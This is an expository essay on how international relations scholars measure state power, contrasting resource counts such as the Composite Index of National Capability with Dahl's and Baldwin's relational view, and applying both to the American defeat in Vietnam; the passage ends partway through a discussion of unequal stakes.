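# Resource-based and relational measures of power in international relations, and their use for AI

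## Power as resources and power as influence over others

Power is the central concept of international relations, the study of how states and other actors deal with one another across borders. Scholars measure it in two main ways. Some count what an actor has, such as population, territory, money, troops or oil. Others look at what the actor can get particular others to do on a particular matter. Resources are easy to count and compare, but actors that have more of everything still lose many contests. Influence is closer to what most people mean by power, but it is much harder to observe. Anyone who ranks AI companies or AI agents by their chips, money or access to other systems is also measuring resources rather than influence, knowingly or not.

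According to Drezner (2019), in *Power*, international relations scholars are sure that power defines their discipline and that they cannot agree on what it means. Nye (2011), in *Power and Foreign Policy*, attributed part of this disagreement to analysts who confuse power defined by resources with power defined by relations.

### Power as a possession

Eighteenth-century European writers believed that a few measurable factors determined a state's power, including its population, territory, wealth, armies and navies. According to the political scientist David Baldwin's *Power and International Relations*, this belief grew into the "elements of national power" approach of Hans Morgenthau's textbook *Politics Among Nations* (1948). Measuring power this way suited the theory of the balance of power, in which states arm or form alliances so that no rival becomes too strong. Judging whether such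 a balance exists requires adding up the strength on each side.

In *World Power Assessment* (1975), Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, calculated power totals for forty countries. He added scores for population and territory, the economy and the military, then multiplied the sum by a score for strategy and will. The United States scored 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5, partly because Cline gave the Soviet Union 0.8 for strategy and the United States 0.3. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin pointed out that Cline was rewarding states with clear plans for aggrandizement, and that he had based the scores on his own preferred strategy for the United States but did not say so until near the end of the book. The best-known index, the Composite Index of National Capability, avoids such judgements by averaging a state's shares of the world totals of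 six resources.

John Mearsheimer has stated the possession view most explicitly. In *Wealth and Power* (2001), a chapter of his book on great-power politics, he defined power as the material assets a state controls, such as armoured divisions and nuclear weapons. He distinguished military power from latent power, the wealth and population a state can draw on to build armed forces. All these assets are power resources, meaning things an actor has and could use to influence others or outcomes.

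### Power as a relation

The rival view took its standard form in 1957, when Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* defined power as a relation between people. Actor A has power over actor B to the extent that A can make B do something B would not have done anyway. Dahl illustrated the last condition with two men directing traffic. The first stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody credits him with any power, because they would have kept to the right anyway. The second is a policeman at a junction where most cars go straight ahead. He has power over the drivers because they turn when he orders them to. Political scientists cite this definition more than any other, though Drezner adds that most of them cite it to criticize it.

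Dahl also turned the idea into arithmetic. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does nothing. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a professor wants a student named Jones to read a certain book over the holidays. Jones has a 1% chance of reading it if the professor does nothing. A polite request doesn't change that chance, so the professor has no power over Jones by that means. Threatening to fail him raises the chance to 99%, so M, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.98.

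The other terms that analysts of relational power use also apply to this example. *Scope* is the matter on which A influences B, here Jones's holiday reading; the threat gives the professor no influence over how Jones votes. *Domain* is the set of actors A influences, which might be Jones alone or everyone on the course. *Weight*, which Dahl's M expresses, is how reliably A gets the result. The *means* is the threat. Dahl distinguished it from the base of power, here the professor's right to fail students, which has no effect until somebody uses it. Both sides bear *costs*, since Jones gives up days of his holiday and the professor may have to carry out an unpleasant threat. Baldwin reports that some theorists credit more power to an actor that gets its way at little cost to itself, or to one that can make others do what is costly for them.

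States differ in which issues they can influence and in how many countries they can influence. In Baldwin's example, Japan may have more influence on economic issues than on military ones, while the reverse may be true of North Korea. Russia influences fewer countries than the Soviet Union did.

The relational view cannot provide a single measure of an actor's total power. Dahl was nearly certain that he could make ten students turn up for an examination on a Friday afternoon. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought nobody could say which of them had more power without first deciding, for some purpose, that the two cases were comparable. The comparison is easy when scope and domain match. If the Senate majority leader can raise from 0.6 to 0.8 the chance that two-thirds of his party's senators back a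 school-funding bill, and a professor's efforts leave it at 0.6, the majority leader has more power over those senators on that bill.

A power relation can exist before anyone uses it, so Baldwin distinguished potential, probable and actual power. Potential power is what A could bring about in a stated situation if it tried, given its actual skill. Probable power also takes into account the chance that A will not care enough to try or will give up early. Actual power, also called achieved control, is the change A brings about. A professor who could frighten Jones into reading the book, but who dislikes threatening students, has plenty of potential power but little probable power. Even the professor's potential power depends on Jones. If Jones has already decided to leave the university, the threat will not work, and a list of the professor's rights would not show this.

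### Money, fungibility and the question of which game

Anyone who hopes to add up power is using money as the model. The owner of an oilfield can sell it and buy a factory, because money is both a common measure of value and a medium of exchange. Politics has no equivalent. To use Baldwin's example, a state that can deter a nuclear attack will have difficulty exchanging that ability for the leadership of the Third World. Power resources vary in *fungibility*, the extent to which a resource useful for one purpose can also serve others. Baldwin put money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises near the top, and hula hoops and two-headed goats near the bottom. He maintained that none of them, including money, was nearly as fungible as a means of political influence as money is in a market. Some resources even become liabilities when the task changes, as the threat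 of nuclear attack would for a candidate for mayor of New Haven.

Scholars still disagree about how much fungibility to assume. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) ranks states by their overall capabilities, later argued that power is more fungible for strong states than for weak ones. Baldwin replied that this confuses the amount of a resource with its fungibility: rich people can buy more things than poor people, but their dollars are no more versatile. Baldwin is right about what the word means, but Waltz's practical point still holds, because a state with many resources of many kinds is more likely to have one that suits the next problem. Drezner adds that a government in a crisis must work with what it already has, whereas over decades it can turn wealth into weapons and ideas into changed preferences abroad. If so, a count of resources might mislead badly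 about a dispute that lasts a month but do rather better over a generation.

Harold and Margaret Sprout, who had once favoured the elements of national power and then repudiated them, proposed that an analyst estimating power should begin with a *policy-contingency framework*, a statement of who is trying to get whom to do what, when, where and by what means. Baldwin gives the example of Guatemala, whose potential power in a border dispute with El Salvador differs from its potential power in trade talks with the United States. A general figure for Guatemala's power would help with neither estimate. He compares the analyst to someone judging whether an architect has enough materials, who should first ask whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

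One objection to measuring power this way is that the work would be endless, since every pair of states and every issue would need its own estimate. The Sprouts conceded that a full set would run to millions of combinations, but argued that most contingencies are too remote to bother with and that excluding them leaves a core of likely ones. A framework can also be broad enough to cover many cases, such as "winning a conventional war against a neighbour". Baldwin thought balance-of-power theorists had been using something like this all along without stating it.

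Actors with more resources often fail to get their way, which Baldwin called the *paradox of unrealized power*. One explanation is that the actor used its resources badly, through lack of skill or will. The other is that its resources did not suit the situation, as if it "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Those who favour the first explanation speak of *conversion*, the turning of resources into actual influence. In war, conversion includes force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its troops and weapons in the field. Baldwin, writing a few years after the American defeat in Vietnam, preferred the second explanation.

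### Why analysts still count resources

Even analysts who care mainly about influence often measure resources, such as population and steel output, because these can be checked at any time. Influence has to be judged from the outcomes of disputes, which come too late for a government planning next year's defence budget. Each outcome also concerns only one issue, so winning a tariff dispute is poor evidence that a state would win a border dispute. Judging an outcome also requires knowing what each side wanted, which governments conceal and sometimes revise once they see how things are going.

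Mearsheimer adds that defining power by outcomes leads to conclusions few would accept. In June 1812 Napoleon invaded Russia with 449,000 front-line troops against Russia's 211,000, and his forces were also better. Six months later he had 93,000 soldiers left to fight the Russians, who had not won any major battles. Weather, disease and a Russian strategy of retreat and scorched earth were the main causes of his defeat. If power means prevailing, Russia was the more powerful state in 1812, which Mearsheimer thinks is plainly false. He also wants to ask how power, as a means, affects political results, and that question becomes circular if power and results are the same thing.

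Mearsheimer grants that the balance of material resources does not predict military success very reliably, because strategy, intelligence, resolve, weather and disease can outweigh it. He claims only that more resources raise the odds of success, above all in long wars of attrition.

Mearsheimer wrote that, on Dahl's definition, an observer can measure power only after the event. Baldwin calls this "simply wrong" because potential power is also a relation, and analysts can estimate it beforehand. Baldwin's position is logically stronger, since Dahl's M is a difference between two probabilities and people routinely estimate probabilities in advance. But analysts need information to make the estimate, and much of what they can look up before a contest is about resources. Baldwin does not deny this. He expects countries with large economies to influence more people on more issues, other things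 being equal. He also finds the Composite Index more useful than most of its rivals because scholars have usually applied it to military questions, which gives it at least a rough framework.

The most recent survey of the subject, Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, argues that power is a capacity, which can fail when used, and should not be equated with either its successful exercise or the things that produce it. A bottle of whiskey has the capacity to make someone drunk, but somebody has to drink it, and the effect depends on the drinker and the company. Kitchen also warns that the figures used to measure resources are often only proxies for them. Military spending rises when a procurement project overruns or officials steal from it, but the army gets no stronger. When Nigeria revised the way it calculates its gross domestic product in 2014, the figure rose by 89 percent,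 so any index that relied heavily on GDP would have recorded a large increase in Nigerian power. Kitchen still wants governments to count resources, one issue area at a time, and then test the numbers in war games and similar exercises that show how an opponent might respond.

### Winning as evidence of influence

In *Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (1976), Jeffrey Hart compared measuring power as control over resources, as control over other actors, and as control over events and outcomes. He argued for the last, because states often get results together that none could get alone. For example, no single member of OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, could raise the price of crude by itself without losing buyers to cheaper sellers.

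Measuring power by outcomes also risks crediting everyone on the winning side with influence. Dahl knowingly took this risk when he and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by influence, using votes from 1946 to 1954. They compared how often the Senate passed a measure when a given senator voted for it with how often it passed when he voted against it. Since nobody had recorded what each senator did before the vote, they used the vote itself as a proxy for his efforts. Dahl noted that a senator who made no effort, but guessed perfectly how the majority would go and voted with it, would land in the top rank. He called this senator a chameleon and observed that in this case the Senate has power over the senator. Better records would identify such a senator. They would also show whether a company president whose new policies are all obeyed instantly got each one from the head of the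 sales department.

The same caution applies to success rates. To illustrate weight, Baldwin compares a country that has a 30 percent chance of achieving its aims in trade negotiations with one that has a 90 percent chance, and calls the second more powerful, other things being equal. If other things are not equal, the ranking can reverse. Suppose the second country's partner had an 85 percent chance of granting the concession unasked, while the first country had no chance without applying pressure. By Dahl's formula, the second country then has a power of 0.05 and the first has 0.30.

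Influence can also occur without an open dispute. B may give way before A does anything, because B knows what A wants and expects trouble. Dahl's original formula handles this badly because it compares what happens when A acts with what happens when A does nothing. From 1976 he therefore treated A's preferences, as well as A's actions, as a possible cause of a change in B's behaviour. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, regards this revision as fundamental. An actor may also prevent a vote or quarrel by keeping an issue off the agenda. A tally of disputes won would miss both kinds of influence, and it would still credit influence to the chameleon, who only sides with the expected winner.

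## The Composite Index of National Capability

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) is the measure of state power most often used by researchers on war. It comes from the Correlates of War project, which the political scientist J. David Singer started in the 1960s to study war statistically. In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey used the index to examine how the distribution of capabilities among the major powers was related to the wars those powers fought between 1820 and 1965. They needed a single figure for each power that was comparable across the whole period. According to the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, their original data covered only the major powers, and the project later added all other states. The current version covers 1816 to 2022.

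Greig and Enterline (2017), in *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation*, the project's codebook, define power as a nation's ability "to exercise and resist influence" and treat material capabilities as one of several things that contribute to it. Many researchers who use the index nonetheless call its score "power". Greig and Enterline explain that the aim was to cover what scholars agreed were the main components of a state's general capabilities, rather than to find the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crises or war. They also report mounting evidence that capabilities and success differ in important ways.

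### How the score is calculated

CINC has six components. Two describe a state's people (total population and urban population), two its industry (iron and steel production and energy consumption), and two its armed forces (military personnel and military expenditure). For each component, the project adds up the figures for all states in a given year and divides each state's figure by that total. A state with 300,000 soldiers in a world of 20 million has a share of 0.015. The score is the average of the six shares:

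CINC = (TP + UP + IS + EC + MP + ME) / 6

Here TP is the state's share of the world's total population, UP its share of the urban population, IS its share of iron and steel production, EC its share of energy consumption, MP its share of military personnel and ME its share of military expenditure. In the codebook's example, a state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 scores 0.031, or about 3% of the world's capabilities. A state would score 1 only if it held the entire world total for all six components. In 2007 China came first with 0.199, followed by the United States with 0.142, India with 0.073, Japan with 0.043 and Russia with 0.039.

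A typing error in an earlier version of the data illustrates the arithmetic. Version 3.0 gave Russia 15.2 million military personnel in 2000 instead of 1.004 million. If the rest of the world had about 20 million, the error raised Russia's share of the world's soldiers from just under 5% to 43%. A sixth of that increase is about 0.06, which matches the fall in Russia's CINC score from 0.11 to 0.05 when the Correlates of War Project corrected the figure. One wrong entry among 72,000 had more than doubled Russia's score and, although other states' troop numbers had not changed, cut each one's share of the world's soldiers by about two-fifths.

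Missing data also affects scores, because the project averages whichever shares remain. If the 0.076 share in the codebook's example were missing, the state's score would fall from 0.031 to 0.022. About 83% of the yearly entries have all six components and another 14% have five, so the problem is mostly confined to poorly documented states and years.

### What the formula assumes

An average with equal weights counts 1% of the world's soldiers the same as 1% of its steel production. If the world has 20 million soldiers and makes 1.5 billion tonnes of steel a year, a government could disband 200,000 soldiers and keep roughly the same score by producing 15 million more tonnes of steel. That might be a reasonable exchange over a long war, since steel becomes tanks and ships, but it would be a poor one for a government facing invasion next month. Armies also need both soldiers and equipment,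 and past some point more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other, although the formula always allows it.

Equal weights favour populous states because the same person can be counted more than once. Someone who lives in a large city counts towards both total and urban population, and counts a third time if he joins the army. The formula also treats a large population purely as an asset, whereas measures of net resources deduct the cost of feeding, policing and protecting it. A raw conscript counts the same as an experienced pilot. Greig and Enterline acknowledge that the assumption of equal contributions is "sometimes questionable", and say that the project was not ready to address the questions that weighting each nation's contribution differently would raise.

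The project wanted to compare states over two centuries, so it chose indicators that had roughly the same meaning throughout. An indicator that works well for European states in 1960 may be useless for a North African state in the same year, or for any state in 1870. As a result, the data set covers iron and steel but not satellites or computer chips, even though it runs to 2022. Even with this approach, the definitions have changed. Urban population meant people in cities of at least 100,000 until 2001 and at least 300,000 from 2002, so a state's figure can change sharply between those two years even if no one has moved.

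The rules for counting soldiers greatly affect some states' scores. According to Our World in Data's *Military personnel* (2026), the figure in version 7.0 covers only regular troops ready for combat on 1 January. A state that mobilizes in March and demobilizes by December therefore shows no increase. The count also excludes reservists and militias, even when a country has no other forces, and the codebook gives Switzerland as an example. This rule also greatly lowers the figure for Israel, which relies on reservists for most of its wartime strength.

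CINC does not account for a state's opponent or purpose, so Russia has the same score for 2007 whether the question is an invasion of Georgia or a naval war with Japan. Greig and Enterline grant that islands are easier to defend and that landlocked states are more exposed to invasion, but they exclude location because it concerns the relationship between nations rather than the characteristics of one. They also exclude political institutions and the competence of leaders because these affect the conversion of capabilities and are not capabilities themselves. Both exclusions make sense in a count of resources, but they leave out much of what an analyst of relational power would want to know first.

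### How a third state can reverse a ranking

Researchers who study pairs of states usually divide one state's CINC score by the other's. This ratio ought to depend only on the two states. In *Measuring national power*, Kadera and Sorokin (2004) proved that it also depends on which other states are included when the scores are calculated.

Suppose, for example, that the index had only two components, steel and soldiers, and at first compared only two states, X and Y. State Z joins later.

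| State | Steel (million tonnes) | Soldiers (thousands) | Score before Z joins | Score after Z joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.165 |
| Y | 40 | 70 | 0.55 | 0.135 |
| Z | 100 | 900 | – | 0.70 |

At first X has 60% of the steel and 30% of the soldiers, so it scores 0.45. Y has 40% and 70%, so it scores 0.55. Z's arrival doubles the total steel but multiplies the number of soldiers by ten. A tonne of steel now adds half as much to a state's score, and a soldier adds a tenth as much. Y's advantage was in soldiers, so it falls behind X, although neither state has gained or lost any steel or soldiers.

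Adding a state to the index can reverse the ranking of two others only if each leads the other in at least one component. Rivals often meet this condition. In 2007 China had far more people and made far more steel than the United States, but the United States spent several times as much on its armed forces.

Such errors are serious for research on power transition theory, according to which war becomes more likely when a rising state challenges a dominant one. Testing the theory requires knowing when one state overtook another. Kadera and Sorokin examined the major powers, whose membership has changed over time, and found that CINC showed transitions that had not occurred, missed some that had, and gave the wrong date and size for others. It also produced false associations between transitions and conflict.

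Their remedy, the Geometric Indicator of National Capabilities, replaces the ordinary average with a geometric mean: the shares are multiplied together and the researcher takes the sixth root of the product. With the two components in the example, this is a square root, and Y's score divided by X's is

√(40 × 70) / √(60 × 30) ≈ 1.25

both before and after Z joins. The world totals appear in both scores and cancel out. Kadera and Sorokin strongly recommend the new measure for studies of pairs. Multiplication brings a difficulty of its own, because a single zero wipes out everything else. In a plain geometric mean, a state that made no steel would score zero however large its army was.

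### Rankings that look wrong

Critics of CINC often begin with its rankings. China has ranked first since the 1990s, and by 2007 its score was 40% higher than the United States'. Israel scored 0.0036 that year, below Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Iraq and Syria. Iraq scored 0.0052 while it was in a civil war and had more than 100,000 American troops on its territory. Bangladesh scored slightly higher than Australia, and North Korea higher than Canada.

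The arithmetic behind these scores is correct. China had more people and more steel than the United States, and the American lead in military spending affects only one of the six components. Israel has few people and little heavy industry. The scores are defensible as a count of the six resources, and China's might even be informative about a war of attrition lasting many years. But they are absurd as estimates of who would win a particular war, such as one between Israel and Iraq in 2007. CINC comes with no stated purpose, so readers can't tell from a score alone that they shouldn't use it this way.

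Baldwin notes that oil and uranium were not power resources before the nineteenth century, because nobody had any use for them. On this view, CINC's ranking of Israel goes wrong mainly because its indicators were chosen before any contest was specified, and less because steel was chosen over a better indicator.

Mark Souva's index is meant to improve on CINC for users who mainly care about military power. Greig and Enterline describe CINC's components as resources a nation could use in a militarized dispute, but most of these components are what Mearsheimer called latent power. In *Material military power*, Souva (2023) argues that common measures look implausible because they concentrate on latent power and count major weapons only indirectly. His index scores every country's armaments yearly from 1865 to 2019, including its main naval, air and land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic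 missiles.

Counting weapons brings the measure closer to what states could use in a war that began tomorrow. It credits a small, heavily armed state for its aircraft and missiles, which CINC records only as part of the state's military budget. But an arsenal is a weaker guide to a long war, in which factories and population matter more. Souva has narrowed the measure's purpose, which Baldwin would approve of, but the index still doesn't account for who the opponent is. The same warships are less useful against a landlocked neighbour than against an island, and counting them doesn't measure how well their crews can fight.

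### Adding strategy and national performance

Another way to improve on a count of resources is to estimate how well a state would use them. Ray Cline, the former CIA official, tried to do this with a multiplier:

Pp = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

Pp is perceived power, C is "critical mass" (population and territory), E is economic capability and M is military capability. S is a score for strategic purpose and W is a score for the will to pursue the national strategy. Like CINC, the first bracket adds different resources together. The second represents conversion, and Baldwin accordingly lists Cline among the writers who explain disappointing results by a lack of skill or will.

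Because the second bracket multiplies everything in the first, Cline's opinions about strategy had a large effect. If he had given the United States the Soviet Union's 0.8 for strategy instead of 0.3, its total would have risen from 35 to at least 48 without any increase in its economic or military capability. This assumes its score for will was no higher than 1. Baldwin's objection to Cline's use of his own strategic preferences therefore applies to a large part of the result.

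Cline was right that resources need direction, but his multiplier would be questionable even if a less partisan judge had set it. It gives each state one score for strategy and will, to be used in every dispute, although a government may be determined to defend its own territory and indifferent to a distant civil war.

In 2000 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, produced a more detailed alternative for the US Army's intelligence staff. Some aggregate indicators had classed the Soviet Union and Iraq as fairly significant powers before the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq proved ineffective in war. Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000) argued in *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* that the older approach treated countries as "bordered resource containers" and ignored how their governments and societies worked.

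Their framework begins with national resources. It keeps population, money and raw materials, and adds technology and enterprise because the researchers expected advances in information technology to change both economies and armies. The next part, national performance, concerns how a country creates resources and turns them into usable power. An analyst examines the external pressures on the country, the state's ability to direct itself and its society, and the ideas that shape the country's goals and how it solves problems. Two countries with the same wealth and the same number of engineers could therefore receive quite different assessments if only one had a government able to organize them.

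Resources and performance together produce military capability, which Tellis and colleagues regard as the ultimate expression of national power. In their framework, a military receives budgets, troops, bases and weapons from its government. It converts these into fighting ability through its strategy, doctrine, training and organization, its relations with civilian leaders and foreign militaries, and its capacity to innovate. The analyst then assesses what the forces can do in ground, naval and air warfare. In turn, the state uses the resources it has produced to maintain its own institutions.

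Tellis and colleagues wanted detailed profiles of a few important countries, examined one at a time, and their framework produces no final score. They warned that some of the information might be too difficult to collect, and argued that any framework simple enough to calculate power automatically would leave out the detail an intelligence agency needs. An analyst still has to make judgements of the kind Cline made, but each appears under its own heading, where a reader can dispute it, instead of being combined in a multiplier. However, the framework describes military potential, so a country could have an excellent profile and still be unable to persuade a trading partner to lower a tariff.

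### Why scholars still use CINC

Researchers can use CINC to compare thousands of pairs of states over two centuries, a task for which a RAND profile is of little use. The index has a score for nearly every state in nearly every year since 1816, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Its six components don't require guesses about national will. Researchers who use it can also compare their results with those of earlier studies, which encourages others to adopt it. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online guide to conflict research, reports that a Google Scholar search for "CINC score" returned 1,200 results for 2000 to 2025, and that studies of conflict that don't use CINC are hard to find.

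The same chapter defends CINC on statistical grounds. Alternatives such as gross domestic product and a measure that deducts the cost of keeping the population alive all correlate strongly with CINC, so replacing one with another is unlikely to change most findings much. The chapter recommends treating all of these measures as proxies for power and reporting when a result depends on which one is used.

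This defence of CINC is fair for studies of large numbers of states, but weaker for comparing two particular rivals. Much of the correlation presumably comes from the huge differences between large and small countries, which any sensible measure would show. In 2007, China's score was more than 50 times Israel's, while Syria's exceeded Israel's by less than a thousandth of the world total. Two indices could therefore agree almost perfectly across all states and still disagree about whether Syria or Israel was stronger.

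## The United States in Vietnam

In 1968, at the height of the American war in Vietnam, the United States had an economy of about $940 billion, while North Vietnam's was a few billion at most. On the Composite Index, the United States had about a fifth of the world's capabilities and North Vietnam less than a hundredth. Around 500,000 American troops were in South Vietnam, fighting alongside an even larger South Vietnamese army. Nearly 12,000 American helicopters served in the war, and American aircraft dropped more bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia than the Allies had dropped in all of the Second World War. North Vietnam entered the air war with a few dozen fighter planes. The United States also had plenty in reserve, since even its largest force in Vietnam was only about a quarter of one percent of its population, as Mack (1975) pointed out in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*.

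The American government wanted South Vietnam to survive as an independent, noncommunist state. The government in Hanoi and its allies in the South, the Viet Cong guerrillas, wanted to unite the country under communist rule. American troops left in 1973 after a peace agreement, and in April 1975 a North Vietnamese army took Saigon. North Vietnam achieved its aim even though it had far fewer resources than the United States and suffered far heavier losses. About 58,000 Americans died in the war, and the Vietnamese government later put its own side's military deaths at 1.1 million.

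### Two explanations of the defeat

According to the historian Arthur Schlesinger, President Lyndon Johnson could not believe that a country as strong as the United States was unable to defeat "night-riders in black pajamas". Baldwin considered this a typical case of the paradox of unrealized power.

Many people blamed the American defeat in Vietnam on a failure to convert resources into power. In their view, the United States had the means to win, but its leaders lacked the skill or the nerve to use them. Baldwin argued instead that the United States had never had as much power in this matter as its resources suggested. A state that can deter an attack on its own territory can't necessarily win the "hearts and minds" of people in a distant country. Analysts who treated these as the same ability overestimated American power in Vietnam, so the outcome was bound to surprise them.

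One of Baldwin's two reasons for preferring this explanation is that a lack of skill or will can excuse any wrong estimate, however bad. He imagined an analyst who can't understand how a country with so many two-headed goats and so much smog could have lost the Third World War, and who decides that its leaders must have lacked skill or commitment. An analyst who reasons like this will never learn that goats don't win wars. Baldwin often heard people argue in earnest that the United States, with so many nuclear weapons and soldiers, must have lost in Vietnam for the same reasons. He wanted analysts to account for these factors beforehand, by including skill in their estimates of potential power and commitment in their estimates of probable power.

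His other reason is that a threat's force depends on the values of the person threatened. If A threatens to beat B and B is a masochist, the threat cannot work, but someone looking for faults in conversion would ask whether A made it clumsily. Baldwin used this example against Klaus Knorr, whose *The Power of Nations* (1975) distinguished the power that states accumulate from the power they actually exercise. Knorr considered the target's perceptions and values only at the second stage, as influences on conversion. Baldwin replied that an analyst needs them from the start. A fleet of bombers is not evidence of power over Hanoi until someone has estimated how much destruction Hanoi would endure.

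The argument about excuses is the weaker of the two. Analysts can abuse the conversion explanation, but armies do sometimes lose through incompetence, and misuse of the explanation doesn't make it false. The argument about the target's values is harder to answer because it applies even to a perfectly competent government with unlimited determination.

Baldwin thought that several military resources could become liabilities. Missiles designed to destroy an enemy's weapons in a first strike may weaken deterrence, presumably because they give the enemy a reason to fire before it loses its own. Nuclear weapons also make it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. Money rarely causes this kind of problem. A family can spend savings meant for a financial catastrophe on a small emergency, but a state that prepares for the worst war may be less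 able to handle a lesser one. Baldwin also gave the example of a state whose preparations for dominating the world by force make it hard to win people over.

### Four contingencies

This section draws on Baldwin's argument to examine the Vietnam War task by task, which he did not do himself. The United States is the actor in each of the following contingencies.

| Target | What the United States wanted | When and where | Main means |
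|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet government | No nuclear attack on the United States | Throughout the war, at home | Nuclear missiles and bombers |
| Communist units in the South | Their destruction in open battle | 1965–1972, mostly in forests and mountains | Infantry, artillery, helicopters, aircraft |
| The leaders in Hanoi | An end to their war in the South | 1965–1972, through attacks on the North and negotiations | Bombing, threats and offers |
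| South Vietnamese villagers | Support for the government in Saigon | Over many years, in the countryside | Money, protection, local knowledge |

The nuclear arsenal was well suited to deterring the Soviet Union, and no Soviet attack came. But it is hard to say how much control the arsenal gave the United States, because on Dahl's formula that depends on how likely an attack would have been without it, which nobody knows. The weapons were of little use for other purposes. When North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, in January 1968, planes loaded with nuclear bombs could not help rescue it quickly.

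Nearly everything on the American list counted in open battle. Communist forces attacked towns across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive of 1968 and, measured by deaths, suffered a dramatic defeat. Mao Zedong had warned that poorly armed forces always lose when they fight a modern army on its own terms. The Viet Cong and North Vietnamese therefore usually avoided such battles and had become skilled at hiding, and American firepower could not force them to stand and fight.

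Whether the United States could make Hanoi stop supporting the war in the South depended on what North Vietnam's leaders valued. According to *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001), American strategists assumed that Hanoi would stop once North Vietnamese casualties reached a certain level. The search for this breaking point bitterly divided Johnson's administration, and by 1967 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded that reaching it would mean virtual genocide. Bombing can do the most harm to a country with a lot of industry, and North Vietnam had little. North Vietnam also received supplies from the Soviet Union and China, and the United States could not bomb those countries without risking a much larger war. Invading the North carried a similar risk, since China had sent its army into Korea in 1950 when American troops approached the Chinese border.

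In the villages, some of the resources most useful in battle did harm. Guerrillas are hard to tell apart from civilians, so an army trained to fight other armies tends to kill civilians as well. Arreguín-Toft notes that this stimulates resistance. Money for schools and wells could help, but only if someone kept the guerrillas away at night. Mao and the North Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap had recognized that if an occupying army spreads out to protect villages, its small detachments are easy to attack, and if it concentrates its forces, most villages have no protection.

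Artillery could therefore help the United States in one valley and hurt it in the next, which no single score for American power could show. Of its four tasks, the United States did best at deterrence and open battle, but no amount of success at these could make up for failure at the other two. It could secure a noncommunist South Vietnam only by persuading Hanoi to stop or by helping Saigon become strong enough to survive alone, which required support in the countryside.

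### Whether resolve belongs in power

Mearsheimer argues that the United States was vastly more powerful than North Vietnam and lost because of nonmaterial factors, which is also how he explains Napoleon's defeat in Russia. The political scientist Michael Beckley likewise finds it strange to call North Vietnam the greater power. He thinks power should be distinguished from resolve, the willingness to make sacrifices for a goal. The United States could have destroyed Hanoi in an afternoon, while North Vietnam could not have harmed any American city.

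Baldwin could accept most of this. He never said that North Vietnam was more powerful in general, and his concept of potential power already leaves out American commitment. Leaving it out is useful because commitment can change while resources stay the same. American resources hardly changed between 1967 and 1969, but the government's willingness to use them fell sharply. An index that combined the two would have shown American power collapsing, and readers could not have told whether the country had lost military resources or the will to use them.

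Hanoi's resolve, by contrast, affected what a given quantity of bombs could achieve even if the United States never wavered. It makes sense to ask what the United States could have done with more determination, but not what bombing could have achieved regardless of how the people being bombed would react. Mearsheimer's separation therefore works well for the resolve of the side applying pressure, but less well for that of its target.

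### Whether Baldwin's account can be refuted

Baldwin complained that analysts could always rescue a bad estimate by blaming skill or will. His opponents could make a similar complaint about him. He can explain a well-armed state's success or failure by saying that its resources did or did not suit the contingency. If his description of the contingency still looks wrong, he can rescue the estimate by narrowing the description, for example from "defeat the Viet Cong" to "defeat the Viet Cong in the villages at night".

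Baldwin (2000) later gave part of the answer in *Success and Failure in Foreign Policy*, where he insisted that analysts must state the goal before they judge success. If someone wants to cross a river, he can succeed by swimming or finding a bridge. Advising him to stay on this side is "a redefinition of success". By this rule, an American official who began by promising an independent South Vietnam could not later count Saigon's survival for two years after the troops left as a success.

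The same article makes the rule harder to apply. Baldwin observes that governments usually have several goals and audiences, that they can partly achieve a goal, and that costs matter in judging success. In Vietnam, the United States also wanted to reassure its allies and impress the Soviet Union. An analyst who wanted to find success could give the most weight to whichever goal went best. Because there were several goals, the analyst also has to write down their relative importance at the start.

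Another difficulty is that Baldwin's rule about the burden of proof doesn't establish how much evidence would be enough to abandon its starting assumption. He proposed that analysts begin by assuming that resources are useful only in particular situations, and relax that assumption as they find evidence of fungibility. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who also doubted that resources were very fungible, had treated fungibility as the basic hypothesis and looked for exceptions. Baldwin defended his starting point partly because he thought scholars were exaggerating fungibility at the time, citing Vietnam and the Arab oil embargo of 1973. That was a reasonable judgement about the scholarship of the 1970s.

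In a fair test of the framework, analysts would write down contingencies and probabilities before a large number of disputes, then compare their record with forecasts based on resources alone. If those forecasts did just as well, there would be little point in using the framework. Baldwin's discussion of Vietnam is not such a test, since he already knew who had won. But some of the necessary information existed when American combat troops arrived in 1965. The Vietnamese communists had fought France from 1946 to 1954, and by the end nearly 200,000 French troops had not been enough to defeat them. Analysts therefore had eight years of evidence about what Hanoi's leaders were prepared to endure.

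### Unequal stakes

Mack wanted to explain why France and other industrial powers had lost so many wars of this kind since 1945. France had controlled Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of only 15,000, but it later lost a war there and another in Algeria, where it had 400,000 troops. Mack argued that the two sides had unequal stakes. The insurgents had a foreign army in their country, so for them the war was total. They could not invade the outside power, so its survival was never in question and the war was limited for its people.

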